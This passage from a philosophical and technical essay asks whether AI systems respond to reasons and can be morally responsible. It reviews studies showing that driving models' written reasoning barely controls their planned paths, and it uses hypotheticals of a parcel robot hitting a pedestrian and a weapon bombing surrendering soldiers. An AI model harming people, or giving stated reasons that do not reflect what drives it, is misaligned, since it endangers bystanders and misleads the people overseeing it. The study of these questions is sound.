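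AutoVLA's text predicts the car's path well, but changing the decision in the text has little effect on the path. The scene or the driving instructions may produce both. A tester who only compared the text with the path would probably conclude, wrongly, that AutoVLA acts on its stated reasons.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the object the model had named, such as a stopped truck, and let the model write new reasoning. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new text never treated the missing object as still present. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the model's path stayed roughly the same. The paper does not report how often this happened.

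In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker connection. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning, including texts that called for an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn, but its path did not change. Another model, OpenREAD, followed the text only when it had no images. This partly conflicts with the finding that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to content, but Chembu and colleagues used a single scene, so the study with 349 events deserves more weight.

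They also asked 13 models questions about the causes of driving decisions. For instance, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. A model's accuracy barely correlated with how closely its planned path matched the real one (r = −0.1), though with only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. A tester should not take a model's good answers about pedestrians as evidence that it will stop for them.

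### Attention and what changes the driving

Another way to look for a network's reasons is to examine its attention weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, these weights determine how much information each part of the input contributes at each step. People often assume that the parts with the largest weights influenced the decision.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked this assumption in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, a transformer that receives a list of nearby objects and plans the car's speed and path. They deleted one object at a time, and scored its relevance as

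R = max(change in speed / 2 m/s, average change in path / 1.5 m).

An object counted as relevant if R was greater than 1. For example, if deleting a slow car ahead raised the planned speed from 5 to 9 metres per second, R would be at least 2. The researchers then tried to identify the relevant objects from the attention weights alone by looking for a sharp drop in the scores from one object to the next. The table gives the results for one of three ways of adding up the weights.

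| Road | Found when one object was relevant | Found when two were relevant | Actually relevant when the method picked one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane each way | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns of results use a lenient threshold and the last column uses a strict one, so no single setting achieved all these figures. When two objects mattered, the network's attention typically identified only one of them. At one junction, it picked out a vehicle that was driving away and missed the one crossing the car's path. The network had learned from a program that adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, which may be why its attention often falls on that vehicle even when removing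 it would make no difference.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose the cut-offs of 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres because listing the same objects in a different order sometimes altered the plan. In about 1% of cases, it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second. The order of a list is never a reason to drive faster or slower, so this is a failure to ignore an irrelevant change. The speed cut-off is also so high that an object could slow the car by 1.5 metres per second and still count as irrelevant.

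More importantly, R measures what affects the driving, not what should affect it. If PlanT ignored a pedestrian in the road, deleting her would change nothing, so she would count as irrelevant. R is also an input-output measure, although the researchers used it to check the attention weights. Changing the network's input and observing the effect was more informative here than looking inside it. Internal signals are more useful when the tester can change them too, as in the earlier experiments that blocked an instruction's direct influence on a robot arm.

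### Using a feature and recognising a reason

Access to the parcel robot's program would settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open. A record of the steps it ran as it drove past the woman in the doorway would show whether it had checked for people or only listened for footsteps. An engineer could also see whether it was looking up stored answers. A solver might prove that a simple part, such as the emergency-stop layer, halts the robot for every scanner reading of less than a metre.

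The tester would still have to decide whether a metre of clearance is enough. If the specification required only 20 centimetres, a solver could prove that the robot always leaves a frail man that much room, but the robot would still be treating him like a bollard. A proof covers every scenario in the family, but people choose which scenarios to include and what response to expect.

Suppose the engineers find a signal in the robot's network that rises when somebody is in the robot's path. When they hold the signal at zero, the robot drives on, and when they raise it on an empty pavement, the robot stops. This is good evidence that the signal controls the stop. But it might respond to any upright shape about the size of a person. To find out, the engineers would need to watch the signal in scenes with wheelchair users, fallen pedestrians and bollards.

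Even if the signal represented people perfectly, it might act only as a switch. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise that a fact is a *sufficient* reason, and to have some grasp of how reasons fit together. The engineers can look for something similar in the planner. For example, the signal might feed into an estimate of possible injury, which grows when a second person steps out and which the planner compares with the harm of a late delivery. That would be closer to weighing reasons than a separate stopping rule for every kind of obstacle.

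However, calling a variable "injury risk" doesn't mean that the robot understands why injuries matter. Some people will think the robot recognises a fact as a reason if that fact plays the right part in its decisions. Others will insist that recognition requires understanding or concern, and they could accept all the engineers' findings without changing their minds.

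## What a passed test says about responsibility

Suppose the parcel robot has passed its tests. It recognises people in an understandable pattern and gives way to nearly all of them, whatever the colour of their coats. Its engineers have found that it weighs possible injuries against late deliveries. One morning, running late, it detects a man with a stick, rates stopping as the right choice, and drives into him anyway. By the moderate standard, it resembles the weak-willed shoplifter, who recognised a sufficient reason not to steal but stole anyway. We hold the shoplifter responsible, but it is much less clear that we should hold the robot responsible.

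The question is only whether the robot is responsible. The company may be to blame whether or not the robot is, and whether or not what happened was under meaningful human control. Some philosophers think the right capacities would be enough to make a robot responsible. Others would also ask whether it feels anything, whether it shares in human life, or how it came to have its values.

### Learning from blame

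The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an airborne weapon, guided by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. He doubts that anybody could fairly be held responsible for this crime. The programmers may have taken every reasonable care and warned the army of the risk, and the commanding officer's orders did not determine what the weapon did. Punishing the weapon seems pointless if it cannot suffer.

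Zac Cogley replies in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that a future military robot could deserve the blame itself. He first argues that such a robot would have to respond to blame to be useful. People behave too unpredictably for fixed rules, so a robot that works among them has to learn, and much of what people learn about new situations comes from moral criticism. The robot would therefore need what Cogley calls "machine guilt", a state, not necessarily unpleasant, that represents that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise how it rates its options.

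Cogley then argues that someone deserves blame when blaming them can properly fulfill the functions of blame. One function is to mark an action as wrong, so the robot must be capable of acting wrongly. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its fault by telling its critics that it is changing its ratings.

A robot that passes the test would be responsible only within the domain it was built for. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could not play chess, and a robot trained to tell soldiers from civilians may be unable to tell students from professors. On this view, the parcel robot might be responsible for how it treats pedestrians, but not for leaving a surprise present where the wrong person will find it.

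The test so far does not cover Cogley's requirement. The tester switched learning off to judge what the robot did on Monday, so the robot could not learn from criticism. The tester would have to switch learning back on, tell the robot that it was wrong to hit the man, and check that it now gives way to other people when it is late. The tester should also criticise it for something it did correctly, because a robot that changed its behaviour after every complaint would be responding to disapproval rather than to whether it had done something wrong.

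Even if the robot passed this extra test, it might not deserve the blame it learned from. A spam filter also revises its ratings when a user tells it that a message was not spam, and a programmer could easily make it apologise. Cogley can fairly answer that a spam filter does not make moral distinctions or represent what it did as wrong. But then most of the argument rests on what it takes to represent something as wrong, and responding to correction is only a small part of that.

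### Doing what the norms require

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) sets a lower standard. It starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as resentment, praise and punishment. Gogoshin concludes that the capacity these practices actually pick out and encourage is the capacity to behave reliably as society demands. On this view, a robot with that capacity would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

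Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him for it. The promise was a moral reason to leave, and the man knew about it all along. Breaking it would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out. Gogoshin infers that the resentment gives the man a further, non-moral reason to keep promises, by making it unpleasant to break them, but does not improve his grasp of the moral reason. Blame thus trains behaviour directly and affects people's reasons only indirectly, if at all. A robot might become equally reliable without feeling anything unpleasant.

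If this is right, a test of reasons-responsiveness is stricter than responsibility requires, because it is meant to show which facts moved the robot. Block's machine, which looks up every answer in a table, would presumably count as responsible if it complied reliably enough. Gogoshin does not claim that such a robot would have everything we value in a moral agent. Moral autonomy, which includes recognising moral reasons and acting on them, is a higher achievement that our practices neither require nor guarantee. Gogoshin warns that if we made it a condition of membership in the moral community, we would probably have to expel many people.

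This seems to understate how much we care about reasons. We resent someone who steps on our foot deliberately far more than someone who stumbles, even if it hurts just as much. Gogoshin is right that we can judge other people's minds only from their behaviour, but we still respond to the reasons we infer from it, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever treats the infection.

Our practices of blaming can also go wrong. In an experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie insisted that people had lost a game they had won. 65% of them held it accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie. The players' responses are good evidence that people will blame robots, but little evidence about whether robots deserve it.

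### Explaining the robot as an agent that chooses

List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it sometimes has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He says we should test for these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses.

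Unlike Fischer, List thinks free will requires alternatives. He reconciles this with deterministic programs by distinguishing levels of description. "The robot has detected a man and is running late" is a coarse description that fits many exact states of the robot's memory. The robot might stop if it starts from some of these states and drive on if it starts from others. Both options are therefore open relative to the coarse description, even though each exact state allows only one.

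A tester can check something close to the third condition. An intention makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would also have acted on it in similar circumstances. If changing what the robot registers about people and deadlines changes its driving in an orderly way, and no comparable pattern appears at the level of single bits in its memory, that would be a reason to explain its actions by what it registers and what it is trying to do.

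List doesn't want the proposal to attribute free will to everything with a goal. We can describe a simple chess computer as choosing the move it rates best, but we can describe it equally well as a function that maps each board position to the next. The second description doesn't mention choice and is arguably simpler, so we needn't credit the computer with free will. The same goes for an emergency-stop layer that halts the robot whenever something comes within a metre. If a robot passes a long and varied test, its behaviour is harder to explain without mentioning its goals, so a pass is some evidence that it makes choices in List's sense.

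What we can explain depends on our tools, so if engineers worked out a short description of the robot's network next year that left out goals and choices, the robot would seem to lose its free will without having changed. List can avoid this result by treating a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, not as the capacity itself. The engineers' discovery would then show that we had been wrong about the robot all along.

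List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. Many animals probably have free will but lack that capacity. So a robot could choose, in List's sense, to drive into the man and still be no more responsible than a dog that bites the postman.

### Whether the robot has to feel anything

A common objection is that the robot isn't conscious, meaning there is nothing it is like to be the robot. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agents do not need consciousness, and in particular do not need it to respond to moral reasons.

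Semler divides this response into steps. Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and let that reason change his route. People often feel something at each step, but it is hard to see why they must. Aleks could learn about the bystander from a text message and work out the rest calmly. Fear and self-interest also lead people to bad decisions, so a decision made without feelings is not always worse.

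The philosopher Carissa Véliz raises an objection that is harder to answer. She thinks moral agents have to feel the pull of moral reasons, and that they can't do so without some sense of what pleasure and pain are. They need not have experienced every kind of pain. A man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work, but that doesn't answer her objection, because he has felt some pleasure and pain and the robot has felt none.

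Semler replies that this small amount of experience contributes less to moral understanding than it seems to. Someone who has only ever been sad does not understand depression on that basis, and might annoy a depressed person by claiming to. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz's supporters therefore need to explain why having felt a little pain should let someone understand the rest of morality, when knowing that creatures avoid pain and that it can ruin their lives should not.

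These examples show that personal experience is not enough for moral understanding, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. Semler accepts that nobody knows of a creature that understands morality without being conscious, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the other side. That claim seems about right for the ability to respond to reasons. The argument is less persuasive about blame, because some theories of responsibility give emotions a central part, and Semler does not expect to convince their supporters.

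Sparrow's point about punishment also depends on feeling. Cogley concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, has to harm someone. But we could still disable a robot in a way that expressed condemnation, and this might deter other robots, teach them something and restore people's trust. If we missed only the pleasure of hurting a wrongdoer, Cogley thinks we should be suspicious of that pleasure.

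### Sharing a form of life

In the first chapter of his thesis, Graff considers whether AI systems can have moral reasons at all, and finds that none of the main accounts of reasons gives a convincing answer. His own answer, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy, is that AI systems, including any we can foresee, have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", roughly the background of common reactions and activities that lets people make sense of each other. Utrecht University summarises this as the idea that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible.

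On this view, when the woman steps out and the robot stops, the risk to her is a good reason for it to stop, but only from our point of view. The robot does not have that reason in the way a passer-by has a reason to pull her back.

An invented case shows why a shared background might matter. A father teaches his daughter to make room on the pavement for people who need it, and points out a wheelchair user, a woman with a pram and a man on crutches. The next day she steps aside for somebody carrying a wedding cake. Her father's examples fit countless rules, including "make room for people with metal equipment", but she extends them as he would because they both react to things in much the same way. In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Graff (2024) argues that machines that learn from examples may generalise wrongly because they lack this background.

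We can test that prediction. It would look weaker if the robot also made room for the cake, and for many other cases that nobody had prepared it for. But the claim in the thesis would survive, because a robot could continue our examples exactly as we do without getting hungry, growing old, being missed at dinner, or otherwise taking part in our lives.

Gogoshin and Graff both treat responsibility as something that exists within a community. Gogoshin thinks a robot becomes a member by complying reliably, while Graff thinks taking part in the community comes first, because it enables someone to have moral reasons. Graff's view would be harder to apply if people and robots spent years arguing with, teaching and forgiving one another. We would then need to know which parts of our form of life a newcomer has to share, which is difficult to say even when the newcomer is human.

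### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza would not hold the robot responsible on the strength of a pass alone, because their theory also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. An agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts:

1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, so that its choices have effects in the world.
2. It accepts that other people may fairly praise or blame it for what it does from this mechanism.
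3. It has come to see itself in this way through appropriate evidence.

Most people take responsibility for their ordinary deliberation as they grow up, without deciding to. A boy throws a ball indoors, breaks a lamp and gets told off, and after enough of these episodes he understands that he causes such things and that others can fairly complain. From then on, ordinary deliberation is his own mechanism, and he is responsible when he acts from it. Judith, who attacked her friend after scientists implanted a violent desire in her, never took responsibility for the process they set up. The third part deals with the case where more thorough scientists could implant the right view of herself in Judith along with the desire.

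No test of present behaviour can show whether a robot meets this condition. An interviewer could ask a talking robot whether it causes its own actions and whether people may fairly blame it, and it might give excellent answers. But it might have learned those answers from years of dealing with pedestrians, or an engineer might have typed them into its standing instructions the night before. To tell which, we would need records of how the robot was made and what has happened to it since.

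Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose one parcel robot came to see itself in the right way through long experience, and the company then copied all its files onto a thousand new robots. All the robots would get the same test results, but only the first has had the experience. Either the others inherit ownership of the mechanism, or the first robot is responsible for its actions and the others aren't, even though they all have the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza developed the ownership condition for people, who can't be copied, and how it applies to this case isn't obvious.

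### Values that engineers put there

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), also think that history matters. They notice that critics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. So they assume for the sake of argument that robots have every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values, and argue that robots might still not be responsible.

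Hakli and Mäkelä's argument relies on an example by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things in life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot whose engineers gave it its values is more like Beth than Ann.

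Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä respond to this difference with another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates a person from scratch with values the person can't get rid of. Mele counts these values as compelled too. A robot that learns has the same problem, because it needs a goal before it has any motivation to learn, and the engineers have to supply that first goal.

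Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his values and ends up as a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this reply, and say that the kind of influence is what matters, because engineering resembles brainwashing more than it resembles an ordinary childhood. But they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, which makes this distinction hard to maintain. Evolution gave us an aversion to pain that few of us could argue ourselves out of. If an unchosen starting goal undermines responsibility whatever its source, it undermines human responsibility too. Their argument is more convincing for values that a robot could never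 revise, however good the reasons against them.

Hakli and Mäkelä defended this conclusion again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Zacharus Gudmunsen replies in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. He compares robots with "design cases", philosophers' stories about people whom somebody designed.

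In a well-known case by Mele, a goddess called Diana knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe. She creates a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man named Ernie, who will perform a particular action 30 years later. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible for that action. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer considers a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with similarly specific intentions. He argues that if we already accept that people can be responsible in a deterministic world, we should not change our minds about Ernie because of what his parents intended decades earlier.

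Other philosophers accept that Ernie is not responsible, but point out that Diana arranged this very action, which nobody does for ordinary people. If Fischer's reply is right, a robot's designers could intend quite specific actions without removing its responsibility, but on the other reply they would have to leave its particular actions open. If the engineers had written a rule that the robot must never slow down when more than five minutes late, they would have settled in advance what it did to the man, much as Diana settled what Ernie would do. Gudmunsen similarly concludes that designing responsible agents is possible, and that the difficulty depends on which reply to the design cases one accepts.

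### Judging or deferring

This view was more optimistic than the one in Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023). The thesis argued that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, and that letting artificial agents evolve was a more promising way to produce moral agents. It also raised the separate worry that a machine might respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible because it relies on moral deference.

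To defer is to accept someone else's moral judgement because of their authority. If you ask a wise friend whether you may break a promise and simply do what she tells you, you may well do the right thing, but she has made the judgement. A parcel robot that sends its operator a picture and waits for instructions is plainly deferring.

Training makes this harder to decide. Cogley suggests that engineers could train a military robot on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people have scored each possible action for how morally correct it is. Those people are no longer involved when the robot is in use, but their scores have shaped the weights in its network. One could say that the robot permanently defers to them, or that it has learned from them as children learn from their parents.

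How the robot's planner handles new cases should help to show whether it judges for itself or only defers. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Somebody who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. If the planner is a language model, a tester can ask it to do all of these things. The tester can also give it the facts of a case together with a mistaken verdict from a supposed expert who overlooked one of them. A planner that only defers will accept the verdict, while one that judges for itself should object and point out the overlooked fact. The cases need to be new because the planner might otherwise have picked up the objection from its training data.

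### Which disagreements more testing could move

Some of these views conflict less than they seem to. Gogoshin allows for a deeper kind of responsibility than the one our practices track, so the robot might belong to the moral community in Gogoshin's sense without deserving blame in Cogley's. List asks about free will, and most of the others could accept his answer. But Cogley does disagree with Hakli and Mäkelä about whether the origin of the robot's values matters. They could agree about every line of its code and every output it would ever produce, and still differ over whether it was responsible for hitting the man.

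| Question | What could provide evidence | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot learn from justified blame? | Criticising it fairly and unfairly with learning switched on | Whether it deserves the blame |
| Do we explain it best as an agent that chooses? | Comparing how well this and simpler accounts predict its behaviour in new scenes | Whether a useful explanation reveals a real capacity |
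| Does it judge or defer? | New cases, mistaken verdicts and requests for explanations | How independent of its teachers it has to be |
| Could it give up the values it started with? | Giving it good reasons against them | Whether unchosen values excuse it even if it could revise them |
| Is the mechanism its own? | Records of its training and later experience | Whether a copy inherits ownership |
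| Does it share our form of life? | Long experience of living and working with robots | Which parts of that life matter |
| Does it have to be conscious? | No test of behaviour | Whether understanding requires feeling |

The last row is the clearest example of a dispute that testing can't settle. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but feels nothing. A zombie would give the same answers as the person in every scenario, so people who disagree about whether it could be responsible would expect the same test results.

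The fourth row gives more reason for hope. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that robots can give up the values their engineers gave them, but whether a particular robot can is partly a question about what it would do. Suppose the company had trained the parcel robot to put punctuality above everything except injuries. The tester could show it how its hurrying affects people who walk slowly, and see whether it comes to care less about punctuality without being told to. If it did, it would look more like the mercenary who became a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä could still object that it changed only because of some deeper goal the engineers had also chosen, but they would then have to explain why the same objection does not apply to the mercenary.

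A failed test is informative on nearly all of these views, because most of them require the ability to respond to moral reasons. List could still credit a robot that lacks this ability with free will.
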